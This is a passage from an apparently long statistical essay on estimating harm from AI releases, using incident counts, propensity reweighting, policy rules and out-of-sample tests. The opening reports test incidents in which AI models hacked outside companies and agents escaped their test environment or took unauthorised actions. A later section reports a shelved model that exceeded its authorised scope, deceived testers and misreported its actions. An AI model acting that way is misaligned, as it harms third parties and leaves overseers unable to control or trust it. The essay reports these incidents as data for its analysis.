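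Another group of incidents shares a contractor, Irregular, which evaluates the security of AI models. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that a Google model accessed the systems of three companies in May during a test run by Irregular. Meta had already disclosed a case involving one company, and Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) attributes it to an error in Irregular's set-up. Digital Trends' *Meta confirms its AI hacked another company's system* also reports that an OpenAI model reached a website. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs that affected three organisations.

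In all these cases, models had internet access that the developers had not intended. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue. The count is again four or one, depending on whether the unit is the developer or the issue.

| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Underlying issue at the contractor | 1 |
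| Developers | 4 |
| Outside organisations | Up to 8, if none was affected twice |
| Test runs | At least 11 |

### One observation or many

There is disagreement about which count is right. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, Irregular argues that the cases came from one evaluation scenario and were "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replies that a shared root cause does not make them a single incident. Anthropic's account complicates Irregular's argument, because each of Anthropic's three incidents involved a different fictional scenario.

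An estimate of total harm should include the damage to every organisation, whatever the cause, while an estimate of how often a contractor's set-up fails should count only one failure. The number of independent observations determines the uncertainty of both estimates.

Suppose the eight organisations were all different and the observation period was a year. Treating them as eight independent events gives a rate of 8 a year, with a 95 per cent interval of about 3.5 to 16. Treating them as one failure that reached eight organisations gives the same estimate but a wider interval. The interval for one observed failure is about 0.03 to 5.6 failures a year, or 0.2 to 45 organisations a year if every failure reaches eight. Even this interval assumes the size of the cluster is known, and Irregular has declined to say whether the problem affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind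 AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

Rates per test run have a similar weakness. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six affected, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six involved the same model, scenario and organisation. The risk was also concentrated in runs that used the faulty set-up, and Anthropic does not say how many of those there were. The overall average is therefore too low for those runs and too high for runs in a properly sealed environment.

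Discoveries of incidents can also depend on one another. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and it found all three incidents within two days. Irregular told the affected developers about the problem in late July, but the public disclosures ran from 30 July to 18 September. A monthly series based on disclosure dates would spread incidents with one cause over three months, making the problem look persistent because of how it was reported. By contrast, a single entry in the OECD's monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers all three Anthropic incidents.

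The year's test incidents should not all be merged into one observation. SC Media's commentary argues that the Hugging Face attack and the Irregular cases were technically different failures, since OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment through an unknown software flaw. In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic agents across 122 runs, according to Digital Trends. (One run can contain several actions, so fewer than 19 runs may have been affected.) The institute had deliberately given at least one of the models internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, so Irregular's mistake cannot account for those actions.

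These groups still overlap. Anthropic's Mythos 5 appears in both the Irregular incidents and the institute's tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models in the Hugging Face incident and, according to CyberScoop, in Irregular's tests. A single cluster size and correlation cannot describe this pattern, so the analyst has to use the correlation between each pair. If each pair of the three groups had a correlation of 0.3, the three together would carry as much information as about 1.9 independent observations.

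Shared causes also limit what a developer can learn by pooling its record with its rivals' records. Suppose four developers each have 36 months of data, equivalent to four independent months. If their harms were unrelated, the pooled 144 months would be equivalent to 16 independent months. Now suppose the correlation between developers is 0.5 in the same month and fades over time at the same rate as before. The design effect of 2.5 then reduces the 16 independent months to 6.4. The standard error is about 2.4, compared with 3 from one developer's record.

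## Estimating harm under a release policy that was not followed

A longer record makes an average of past harm more precise, but the average still describes the decisions the developer made. A developer that opened its newest model in some months and restricted it in others may want to know how much harm would have occurred if it had always restricted the model, or had opened it only in calm months. It can estimate this from the months when its decision matched the other policy, but only after correcting for how those months differed from the rest.

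### Causal effects along one history

The potential-outcome framework of Bojinov and Shephard grew partly out of experiments at AHL Partners, a London hedge fund. To compare the trading costs of human traders and computer algorithms, the fund randomly assigned orders in ten stock-index futures markets to one or the other. The framework defines a causal effect as the difference between a period's potential outcomes under two sequences of decisions.

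For a release policy, the natural comparison is between opening the model every month and restricting it every month:

$$Y_t(1,\dots,1) - Y_t(0,\dots,0).$$

A record contains at most one of these two sequences, and a developer that varied its decisions followed neither. Ham, Lindon and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Confidence Sequences*, note that companies often want to know this effect but cannot estimate it without strong assumptions. Bojinov and Shephard therefore define a more modest one. They leave the decisions before month $t$ as they were and vary only the decision in month $t$:

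$$\tau_t = Y_t(D_1,\dots,D_{t-1},1) - Y_t(D_1,\dots,D_{t-1},0).$$

The average of $\tau_t$ over all months is the extra harm that opening the model causes in the month of opening. This average depends on what the developer did earlier, since opening a model in June may do less extra harm if attackers already had it in May.

### Reweighting by the propensity

Estimating past harm under another policy requires three conditions:

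1. The developer's decisions were as good as random given the recorded circumstances. Among months that look the same in the record, it was no more likely to open the model when opening would do little harm.
2. There was overlap: in every kind of circumstance, the developer might have taken either decision.
3. Carry-over was limited. Harm in a month depended on the decision in that month and perhaps a few earlier ones, but not on the whole past.

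Suppose for now that there is no carry-over at all, so that each month has only two potential outcomes, $Y_t(1)$ under open release and $Y_t(0)$ under restriction. Let $e_t$ be the propensity to open the model in month $t$, given the history. Multiplying harm by $D_t$ keeps it in open months and sets it to zero in restricted ones. Dividing by the propensity then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{D_t Y_t}{e_t}\,\middle|\,H_{t-1}\right] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[D_t\, Y_t(1) \mid H_{t-1}\right]}{e_t} = \frac{e_t\,\mathbb{E}\left[Y_t(1) \mid H_{t-1}\right]}{e_t} = \mathbb{E}\left[Y_t(1) \mid H_{t-1}\right].$$

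The second equality holds because the decision is as good as random given the history, so the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations. Overlap ensures that $e_t$ is not zero. Averaging over $n$ months gives the inverse-propensity estimates of harm under open and restricted release:

$$\hat{\mu}_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{D_t Y_t}{e_t}, \qquad \hat{\mu}_0 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{(1-D_t)\, Y_t}{1-e_t}.$$

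A decision with a propensity of 0.25 counts four times, because the developer makes it, on average, in one of four similar months.

In the following constructed record, the developer usually opens its model in calm months and restricts it in tense ones.

| Kind of month | Decision | Number of months | Harm per month | Propensity of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Open | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
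| Calm | Restricted | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Tense | Open | 1 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Tense | Restricted | 3 | 10 | 0.75 |

Average harm was (3 × 4 + 20)/4 = 8 in the open months and (2 + 3 × 10)/4 = 8 in the restricted months, so the decision appears to make no difference. Yet open release does twice as much harm as restriction in both kinds of month. The raw averages hide this because three of the four open months were calm and three of the four restricted months were tense. Reweighting gives

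$$\hat{\mu}_1 = \frac{1}{8}\left(\frac{3 \times 4}{0.75} + \frac{20}{0.25}\right) = 12, \qquad \hat{\mu}_0 = \frac{1}{8}\left(\frac{2}{0.25} + \frac{3 \times 10}{0.75}\right) = 6.$$

These are the averages the developer would have seen over the eight months if it had always opened the model or always restricted it.

### The price of reweighting

The estimates are exactly right here only because the developer's decisions split in the same proportions as the propensities. With the same propensities, the developer could by chance have opened the model in two calm months and two tense ones. The estimate for open release would then be 21.3 instead of 12, because each tense month with an open release counts four times.

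Bojinov and Shephard derive the variance of the estimated effect in a single month. Writing $y_1$ and $y_0$ for the month's two potential outcomes, it is

$$\frac{\left[\,y_1(1-e_t) + y_0\,e_t\,\right]^2}{e_t\,(1-e_t)}.$$

This comes to 33 in a calm month and 1,633 in a tense one. The average effect over the eight months is 6, and its estimate has a standard error of 10.2. With the same mix of months, the developer would need 93 months of data, nearly eight years, to reduce the standard error to 3, half the effect.

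Correlation between months does not make this worse. Bojinov and Shephard treat only the decisions as random, so the errors from different months are uncorrelated even when harm comes in long bad spells. Correlation becomes a problem again when generalising to other possible histories.

The same reasoning gives an exact test of whether the decision has any effect. If it had none, each month's harm would have been the same under either decision, so the analyst can repeatedly redraw the eight decisions using the known propensities and recalculate the estimate. In the constructed record, this produces a difference of at least 6 in either direction with probability 0.58. Eight months are therefore far too few to rule out that open and restricted release are equally harmful.

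Predicting harm can make the estimate much more precise. Bojinov and Shephard subtract from each month's harm a prediction that uses only information from before the decision. The prediction is the same for either decision, so subtracting it does not change the effect being estimated. If the developer predicts a harm of 3 for calm months and 15 for tense ones, the standard error falls from 10.2 to 1.5. Predicting this well requires a fairly accurate understanding of what drives harm, but a poor prediction only makes the estimate less precise and does not bias it.

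### Choosing the best rule in a class

Kitagawa and colleagues, who first circulated their method in 2022 and revised it in June 2026, use the reweighted record to choose a policy. Let $U_t$ be welfare in month $t$, and let $g$ be a rule that prescribes 1 for open or 0 for restricted release. In the version that averages over histories, the estimated welfare of the rule is

$$\hat{W}(g) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left[\frac{U_t\,D_t\,g(H_{t-1})}{e_t} + \frac{U_t\,(1-D_t)\left(1-g(H_{t-1})\right)}{1-e_t}\right].$$

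A month contributes to $\hat{W}(g)$ only if the developer's actual decision matched what $g$ prescribes. The analyst specifies a class of rules, calculates $\hat{W}(g)$ for each, and chooses the rule with the highest value. Kitagawa and colleagues call this time-series empirical welfare maximisation.

If only the kind of month matters, the class contains four rules. Suppose that open release brings an extra benefit of 3 in every month. The constructed record then gives these estimates:

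| Rule | Estimated harm | Extra benefit | Estimated welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always open | 12 | 3 | −9 |
| Always restrict | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| Open in calm months only | 7 | 1.5 | −5.5 |
| Open in tense months only | 11 | 1.5 | −9.5 |

The method yields a policy of opening the model only in calm months. Opening it adds 3 in benefit in any month, but adds 2 in harm in calm months and 10 in tense ones. If the developer considered only harm, it would always restrict the model.

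Because the estimates contain errors, the chosen rule $\hat{g}$ may not be the best rule $g^*$. Its regret is the welfare lost in the next period as a result. Let $W_T(g)$ be expected welfare in that period and $\bar{W}(g)$ the average expected welfare of the rule in past periods. The argument of Kitagawa and colleagues then runs

$$W_T(g^*) - W_T(\hat{g}) \;\le\; c\left[\bar{W}(g^*) - \bar{W}(\hat{g})\right] \;\le\; 2c\,\max_{g}\left|\hat{W}(g) - \bar{W}(g)\right|.$$

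The first inequality is an assumption that links past welfare to future welfare. The second holds because $\hat{g}$ was chosen for its score in the record, which was at least as good as that of $g^*$. It can therefore actually be worse than $g^*$ by at most the combined error in their estimates.

At the square-root rate mentioned earlier, the expected estimation error is at most $C/\sqrt{T-1}$, so quadrupling the number of periods halves the bound. For a larger class of rules, the bound also grows with the square root of the class's complexity, because a more flexible class contains more rules that can look good by luck. A further term grows with the strength of the dependence over time.

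The constant depends on the range of possible outcomes and on how close the propensities come to 0 or 1. A developer that thinks harm could reach 1,000 in a month would get a very loose bound, even if no recorded month exceeded 20. If the analyst has to estimate the propensities, regret shrinks at the rate for the propensities or the rate for welfare, whichever is slower.

A rule that does well on average may do badly in the circumstances the developer now faces. Kitagawa and colleagues show that, if the class contains a rule that is best in every circumstance, regret in the present circumstances is at most average regret divided by a probability, which can be that of the rarest kind of circumstance when there are only a few kinds. For example, if one month in five is tense, the bound for a tense month is up to five times the average bound.

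The alternative is to give more weight to past months that resemble the present one. This needs no such assumption about the class, but the bound shrinks more slowly as data accumulate. With one continuous measure of circumstances, it shrinks in proportion to $T^{-2/5}$, so cutting it to a quarter takes 32 times as much data instead of 16.

### The Covid-19 application

Kitagawa and colleagues apply the method to Covid-19 restrictions in the United States, using 92 weekly observations from April 2020 to January 2022. The choice each week is either to relax restrictions or to keep or tighten them. They infer each week's choice from changes in a stringency index compiled at Oxford. The outcome is the number of deaths two weeks later.

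They estimate the propensity to keep or tighten restrictions with a logistic regression on seven variables: cases, deaths, the changes in both, stringency, vaccine coverage and economic conditions. All the estimated propensities lie between 0.3 and 0.9, so no week gets an extreme weight.

The class consists of rules that keep or tighten restrictions when every variable is on a certain side of a threshold, and relax them otherwise. Kitagawa and colleagues estimate rules with two, three and four variables:

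| Variables | Change in weekly deaths | Stringency | Vaccine coverage (%) | Change in weekly cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | above −745 | below 62.6 | not used | not used |
| 3 | above −1,007.5 | below 62.6 | below 115.2 | not used |
| 4 | above −1,007.5 | below 62.6 | below 115.2 | above −50,842.5 |

Under the two-variable rule, officials should not relax restrictions if the index is below 62.6 and weekly deaths have not fallen by at least 745. The thresholds barely change when variables are added, which Kitagawa and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. But all three rules come from the same 92 weeks, so a chance pattern in those weeks would affect them all. The main text reports no out-of-sample test and no margins of error for the thresholds.

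Searching for the best thresholds also takes much longer as variables are added. Kitagawa and colleagues estimate 12 hours with five variables and 4,459 hours with six. For all seven, they use a decision tree instead, and the resulting policy is stricter when the economy is doing relatively well. The criterion counts only deaths, however, so the economy matters only as a predictor of deaths, and the burden of restrictions is left out.

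That makes the estimated rules puzzling. The method could have selected rules that would never have relaxed restrictions in any of the 92 weeks, but it selected rules that sometimes did. According to the estimates, relaxing restrictions in some weeks led to fewer deaths. This could be chance, or officials may have relaxed restrictions when they expected deaths to fall for reasons that the seven variables don't capture.

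Kitagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot show whether decisions were as good as random given the recorded circumstances. They consider this assumption reasonable because officials in the first two years knew little about the disease beyond the observable data. They also assume that only the latest two decisions affect the outcome, and that current infections do not affect deaths more than three weeks ahead. For the second of these assumptions, they cite an early estimate from China of 17.8 days from infection to death, though they say it is unclear whether the assumption holds in general. The application shows that the method can produce a plausible rule from a short record, but not that following the rule would have saved lives.

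### Private test results

Unlike those officials, AI developers know much more about a new model than the public record contains. They test it before release and base their release decision partly on the results.

OpenAI, for example, cancelled a planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model exceeded its authorised scope, was more deceptive than its predecessor and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done.

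An outside analyst cannot use these results to estimate a propensity. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the original report did not say which ones. The record also lacks the benefits of releasing the model, which Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes as better at completing complex tasks and less prone to stopping early.

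Private information can badly distort estimates of harm. In a constructed example, half of a developer's models pass its private tests and half fail. The developer openly releases 90 per cent of the models that pass and 10 per cent of those that fail, and restricts the rest.

| | Harm if open | Harm if restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Models that pass | 2 | 1 |
| Models that fail | 20 | 10 |
| True average over all models | 11 | 5.5 |
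| Average in the public record | 3.8 | 9.1 |

Open release does twice as much harm as restriction, but to an outsider it appears to do less than half as much. Reweighting does not help the outsider, because without the test results every model seems to have the same propensity of 0.5. The developer can reweight by the true propensities of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives the correct averages of 11 for open release and 5.5 for restriction.

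If the developer instead never opens a model that fails, its record contains no outcomes of opening such a model, so the developer cannot make the correction either. Publishing test results would therefore help outside analysts only to the extent that developers have released models with bad results.

Without further assumptions, such a record provides only bounds on the expected harm of opening every model. If half the models pass and do a harm of 2 when open, and harm ranges from 0 to 100, the expected harm is between 1 and 51. The lower bound applies if every failed model would have been harmless. We can't tell from the outcomes whether the tests were too cautious or well judged.

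Courts face the same difficulty, which *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) calls the selective labels problem. A judge who sets cash bail never learns what the arrestee would have done if released without a deposit. The judge may also act on courtroom impressions that researchers do not have.

Ben-Michael and colleagues use an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, to avoid assuming that the judge's decisions are as good as random. The judge received an algorithm's recommendation in a randomly selected subset of cases. We don't know how many people given cash bail would have stayed out of trouble without it. But randomisation makes the arrestees with and without a recommendation comparable, so this unknown cancels out when one compares the judge's error rates in the two groups. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's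 decisions.

A developer could in principle compare two review procedures in the same way, for instance by giving its release committee an additional risk rating for some models chosen at random. This would show which procedure makes fewer mistakes, though not how much harm any withheld model would have caused. However, the method needs many cases that do not influence one another, and a developer releases only a few major models a year.

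### Rules that leave no overlap

A developer with a fixed rule makes the same decision whenever the circumstances are the same. Its propensities are therefore all 0 or 1, and reweighting cannot be used to estimate the harm from decisions the developer never makes.

Suppose the developer in the eight-month example had always restricted its model in tense months, and otherwise behaved as before. An analyst who applied the formula for open release anyway would get

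$$\hat{\mu}_1 = \frac{1}{8} \times \frac{3 \times 4}{0.75} = 2.$$

The true figure is 12. The tense months add nothing to the sum, so the calculation treats opening the model in those months as harmless. The estimate for restricted release is still 6, so the developer would conclude that it should always open its models.

The developer can still estimate the harm of always restricting, which is 6, and of opening only in calm months, which is 7, because it has examples of every decision that these two policies require. Without overlap, it can compare only policies that match past practice in every situation where past practice did not vary.

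This is a serious limitation for the most dangerous models. If only vetted customers can use models that specialise in finding security flaws, as with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, there is no record of what happens when that kind of model is released openly. Weaker models that were open to everyone are a poor substitute, since developers restricted the newer ones because they considered them more dangerous.

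Comparing developers with different rules might provide some overlap, because one might open a model that another would have restricted. But developers also differ in their customers, safeguards and ability to detect misuse, so the analyst would have to record all the differences that affect harm.

A test-score threshold allows a narrower comparison. A developer might release every model that scores at least 80 and withhold the others. Models that score 79 and 81 may be almost equally dangerous. If they are, the difference in harm between months with a model just above the threshold and months with one just below it estimates the effect of releasing a borderline model. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It requires many models near the threshold and provides no information about a model that scores 40.

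A developer that decides carefully will produce little overlap unless it randomises or stages some releases. Useful variation comes from decisions that had little to do with expected harm, such as delaying a launch by a month because computing capacity was short. Even then, the analyst has to check that the shortage did not affect harm in other ways, for instance by limiting how many people could use the older models.

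### Carry-over and published weights

Suppose circumstances never change and the developer decides each month by tossing a coin, so that the first two conditions hold perfectly. Monthly harm is 2 under restriction. Opening the model adds 2 in the same month and another 3 in the next, because attackers need time to make use of it:

$$Y_t = 2 + 2D_t + 3D_{t-1}.$$

Average harm is 5.5 in open months and 3.5 in restricted ones. The difference of 2 is correct for how much opening the model raises harm in the same month, but the long-run difference is 5, because always opening it would cause a harm of 7 a month and always restricting it would cause 2. If opening brings a benefit of 3 a month, a developer that looks only one month ahead will open the model every month, and its welfare will be 2 a month lower than if it never did.

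Bojinov and Shephard also define delayed effects. In this example, comparing months that follow an open month with months that follow a restricted one gives the missing 3. Because the immediate and delayed effects add up here, their sum of 5 is the difference between the two permanent policies. Kitagawa and colleagues similarly extend their method by adding the next period's welfare, given today's decision, to the current period's.

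The longer the carry-over, the longer the sequences of decisions that must be matched. Ham and colleagues explain that one can assume only the last $p$ decisions matter. If a coin toss determines each month's decision, the probability that the last six decisions were all to open the model is 1/64, so a 36-month record would contain 0.5 such sequences on average, and each would get a weight of 64.

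A limit on carry-over is most plausible for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can restrict access again. Some harm may still continue if attackers have already used the model to find security flaws or steal data. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and keep running the model elsewhere, even after the developer stops distributing them.

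Publishing a model's weights is permanent. Bojinov and Shephard note that when a unit stays treated once treatment begins, month $t$ has only $t+1$ potential outcomes instead of $2^t$. For published weights, there is one for each month in which they could have been published, up to month $t$, and one for not publishing them by then. Each model still follows only one of these paths.

Overlap also ends once a model's weights are public, because no period in the record has outcomes both with and without the weights in circulation. Comparing outcomes before and after publication attributes to publication the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime, such as the arrival of stronger rival models or better defences.

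Looking at many models helps only partly. Months in which the developer publishes nothing still include harm from the weights it published earlier, so they overstate the harm under a policy of never publishing. With enough variation, the analyst could estimate how much one more publication adds to that month's harm, given what is already in circulation. To estimate the total effect, the analyst would still have to add up the harm for as long as people use the model.

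If the extra harm is 3 in the first month and falls by 10 per cent each month, it adds up to 30. The first six months account for only 14 of that, and the first year for 21.5. Kitagawa and colleagues allow effects to last indefinitely, but they match only the most recent decisions, and the resulting bias disappears only if older decisions matter less and less. Harm from published weights may fade as better models replace them. It may also grow for a time, as people remove the safeguards and build new tools around the model, and then the total could not be reliably estimated from the first few months.

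## Rolling windows and out-of-sample tests

An analyst who fits a rule to the whole record and then judges it on that record will overrate it, because the rule has adapted to the accidents of those months as well as to any lasting pattern. An out-of-sample test judges a rule on outcomes that played no part in making or choosing it. For a record in time order, the standard form is rolling-origin evaluation, where the origin is the point from which each forecast looks ahead:

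1. Fit the rule to the first few months, which form the window.
2. Fix the rule, so that nothing learned later can change it.
3. Score it on the next month with a loss, such as the squared error of a forecast.
4. Move forward one month and repeat the first three steps until the record ends.
5. Average the losses.

Suppose monthly harm was 4, 6, 5, 7, 9 and 8, and the rule forecasts next month's harm as the average over a window of past months. A rolling window always contains the latest three months. An expanding window contains every month so far, and a fixed window always contains the first three.

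| Month | Actual harm | Rolling forecast | Expanding forecast | Fixed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 9 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 7 | 6.2 | 5 |
| Average squared error | | 4.7 | 6.5 | 9.7 |

The average of all six months is 6.5, and its squared error over those months is 2.9. This understates the forecast's error, because the analyst calculated the forecast from the same outcomes.

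The rolling window does best here because harm is rising. If the process were stationary, an expanding window would do better, because old months would be as informative as new ones. A fixed window suits a rule that nobody can revise, such as a threshold written into a contract, and the test then measures how fast the rule goes out of date.

### How the future leaks into a test

Machine-learning researchers often use cross-validation instead. They shuffle the observations, divide them into groups, and predict each group with a model fitted to the others. With a time series, this means predicting some months partly from later ones. If a new way around a safeguard causes damage from July to September, a model fitted to data from August and September can easily predict the damage in July.

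In the earlier example, monthly harm has a standard deviation of 6 and a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring months. The best forecast from past months has a typical error of 3.6, which falls to 2.8 if the analyst also knows the month after the one being forecast. Shuffling can give the analyst that later month, so a shuffled test can show a smaller error than any real forecaster could achieve.

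Later information can also leak into the test through the data. A fair test gives the rule only the reports that were available when the developer would have used it, because of the reporting delays that Abraham and colleagues correct for. An analyst who downloads today's database and cuts it off at June 2025 gets a more complete record of June than anyone had that summer. Any correction for reporting delay also has to estimate the delay pattern from earlier cases.

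When harm is delayed, an out-of-sample test needs a gap between the decisions used to fit a rule and those used to score it. If the damage from a release takes three months to appear, a rule fixed at the end of June can be fitted only to decisions made up to the end of March.

### Choosing the length of the window

Lengthening the window reduces chance error in the average but includes more out-of-date periods. The best length depends on how fast expected harm is changing. Suppose expected harm rises by $d$ every period, and actual harm varies around it with standard deviation $s$, independently from period to period. The forecast for period $T$ is the average harm over the previous $m$ periods.

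These periods lie between 1 and $m$ steps before $T$, so they are $(m+1)/2$ steps old on average, and the forecast is too low by $d(m+1)/2$. The noise in the average has variance $s^2/m$. Adding the squared bias to the variance gives the expected squared error in the estimate of expected harm:

$$\text{squared error} = \frac{d^2(m+1)^2}{4} + \frac{s^2}{m}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives the condition for the best window:

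$$m^2(m+1) = \frac{2s^2}{d^2}.$$

With $d = 1$ and $s = 10$, the right-hand side is 200 and the solution is about 5.5. Since $m$ has to be a whole number, the best choice is 6.

| Window in periods | Squared bias | Variance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100.0 | 101.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 33.3 | 37.3 |
| 6 | 12.3 | 16.7 | 28.9 |
| 12 | 42.3 | 8.3 | 50.6 |
| 24 | 156.3 | 4.2 | 160.4 |

A drift of 1 a month is hard to detect when the noise is 10, but over 24 months it makes the long average a worse forecast than last month's figure. If the drift were half as fast, the best window would be nine months.

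Correlated noise reduces the effective sample size, so averaging removes less of it. With a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring months, the best window increases from six months to seven, but the squared error rises from 29 to 80.

An analyst who knows that the drift is steady can do better by fitting a straight line and extending it by one month. With independent noise, this removes the bias and leaves a variance of

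$$s^2\,\frac{4m+2}{m(m-1)}.$$

A straight line fitted to 24 months of data has a squared error of 17.8, which is lower than any average can achieve. With six months of data its squared error is 86.7, three times that of the six-month average, even though the straight line is the correct model. The line needs at least 16 months of data to have a lower error than the best average, and the drift has to stay the same throughout those months.

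In practice nobody knows $d$ or $s$, so analysts usually try several windows and compare their out-of-sample losses. Those comparisons are themselves uncertain.

### Testing whether one rule is better than another

Let $\Delta_t$ be the loss of one rule in month $t$ minus the loss of another. In 1995 the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed testing whether the expected difference is zero by dividing the average difference by its standard error:

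$$\text{test statistic} = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{\sqrt{\hat{V}/n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of scored months, and $\hat{V}$ is the variance of the differences, adjusted for their correlation over time. If the two rules have the same expected loss, the statistic is unlikely to be above about 2 or below about −2 in a long record.

In the example with a drift of 1 and independent noise of 10, the six-month window has a lower expected loss than the 12-month window, by 21.7. But if the noise is normally distributed, the monthly loss differences have a standard deviation of about 90, because each month's outcome contains noise that no forecast can predict. Over 24 scored months, the standard error is about 18 and the test statistic will typically be about 1.2. Even if the differences were uncorrelated, the developer would need almost six years of scores before it could expect a test statistic of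 2. The developer would learn much sooner that a 24-month window is too long, since its expected loss is 131 a month higher than the six-month window's.

Diebold and Mariano take the two series of forecasts as given, so their test applies equally to forecasts from a statistical model, a committee or a rule of thumb. It assesses only which series had the lower expected loss, not which model is closer to the truth.

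In 2006, Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White instead held the forecasting method fixed, including the length of its window, and let the estimates change as the window moved. Estimation error then counts as part of the method's performance, so the six-month average is better than the six-month straight line, because six months is too little data to estimate a slope. The theory requires a window of limited length, which rules out an expanding one. As an expanding window grows, its estimation error shrinks, so early and late scores would measure methods of different quality.

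Giacomini and White also ask whether information available today predicts which method will do better next month. Suppose rule A's loss is 2 lower than rule B's in quiet months and 8 higher in tense months, and one month in five is tense. The average difference is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0, so a test of the average would find no difference between the rules. But a developer that can tell which kind of month is coming should use A in quiet months and B in tense ones. This is again the distinction between expected and conditional expected harm, applied to forecast accuracy.

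### Trying many rules on the same history

An out-of-sample score stops being out-of-sample once the analyst uses it to choose among rules. Suppose someone tests 20 rules that are no better than the current one. If the tests are independent and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 per cent. With the standard error of 18 from the window example, the best of the 20 will on average appear to beat the current rule by about 34, which is more than the real advantage of the six-month window over the 12-month one.

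White's reality check, which he published in 2000, corrects for the search by testing the best rule against what luck alone could have produced:

1. Calculate how much each rule improves on a benchmark in every scored month, and note the largest average improvement.
2. Subtract each rule's own average improvement from its monthly figures, so that no rule has any advantage left.
3. Resample the months in blocks, keeping the results of all rules for the same month together, and note the largest average improvement in the new series.
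4. Repeat step 3 several thousand times. The p-value is the share of these simulated maxima that are at least as large as the real one.

To be significant at the 5 per cent level in a one-sided test, the improvement has to exceed about 1.6 standard errors for a single rule and 2.8 for the best of 20 independent rules. Rules that are nearly copies of one another need a smaller correction, and the method allows for this automatically because the resampling keeps months intact. But the method does not make up for a short record, because the block bootstrap understates uncertainty when bad spells are long.

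The correction works only if it accounts for every rule the analyst tried, including those discarded after a first look. Even an honest analyst cannot fully meet this condition with public incident databases, because many people have studied the same series and a rule proposed today may be based on patterns that others found in it. Only scores computed on months after the analyst wrote the rule down avoid this problem.

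### Why a forecast test is not a policy test

All these comparisons assume that every rule receives a score in every month. Forecasts meet this assumption because the analyst can compare any number of them with the same outcome once the month is over. A release policy, however, is scored by the harm that follows from its decision. If a candidate policy would have opened the model in May but the developer restricted it, the record contains no score for that policy in May.

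Suppose the candidate policy agrees with the developer's actual decision in 12 of 18 scored months. If there is overlap, the developer can estimate the candidate's average score by reweighting those 12 months by the propensity. This estimate is noisy, so the developer needs even more months to distinguish between policies than between forecasts.

Forecasts can also influence the outcomes used to judge them. Suppose a forecast puts next month's harm under open release at 20. The developer restricts the model because of this forecast, and the harm is 4. An analyst who ignores the restriction would record a squared error of 256 for a forecast that may have been exactly right. The forecast was for open release, so the analyst cannot score it against the outcome under restriction.

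An accurate forecast can still lead to a bad decision. If opening a model is worthwhile only when it adds less than 5 to harm, and the true figure is 5.5, the model should stay closed. A forecast of 4.5 is off by only 1 but would lead to opening it, while a forecast of 12 would lead to the right decision despite being off by 6.5.

### The antibiotic study

In one medical case, researchers could test a policy directly. Ribers and Ullrich studied Danish patients with suspected urinary tract infections in *Battling Antibiotic Resistance* (2019). Antibiotics help only if bacteria are the cause, and laboratory results take two to four days, so doctors have to decide whether to prescribe before they know. The data cover 95,594 first consultations from 2010 to 2012 in which the doctor sent a sample for testing.

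Ribers and Ullrich's algorithm predicts the risk of a bacterial infection from 1,266 variables, including earlier prescriptions and test results. The policy uses two risk thresholds. Patients below the lower threshold wait for the test result, and patients above the upper one get antibiotics immediately. The doctor decides for patients in between. They look for the thresholds that reduce prescriptions the most without reducing the number of bacterial infections treated immediately.

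They evaluate the predictions in each of the 24 months of 2011 and 2012, training the algorithm only on earlier data. They reject random splits because a real policy would apply to future patients, who may differ from past ones. The training window expands from one year to almost three. Repeating the analysis with a one-year rolling window did not change their conclusions.

The length of the evaluation period involves a similar trade-off to the length of the window. Patients change over a long period, so one pair of thresholds cannot suit all of them, but a short period has so few patients that results and thresholds vary a lot by chance. Ribers and Ullrich choose one month for evaluation.

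They then measure how much the policy depends on hindsight. With thresholds chosen after each month's results were known, the policy would have reduced prescriptions by 9.57 per cent. In a more realistic version, they choose thresholds using the latest month of results, apply them for the following week, and then update them. This version reduces prescriptions by 7.42 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 6.77 to 8.07.

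Most of the difference comes from deliberate caution. When Ribers and Ullrich set the realistic version to achieve the full reduction, it failed to keep the number of treated infections constant in eight of 23 months. They therefore aimed for 80 per cent of the potential reduction, or about 7.7 per cent. The policy came close to that target, although the number of treated infections still changed significantly in four of the 23 months. An evaluation based only on hindsight would not have shown the need for this safety margin.

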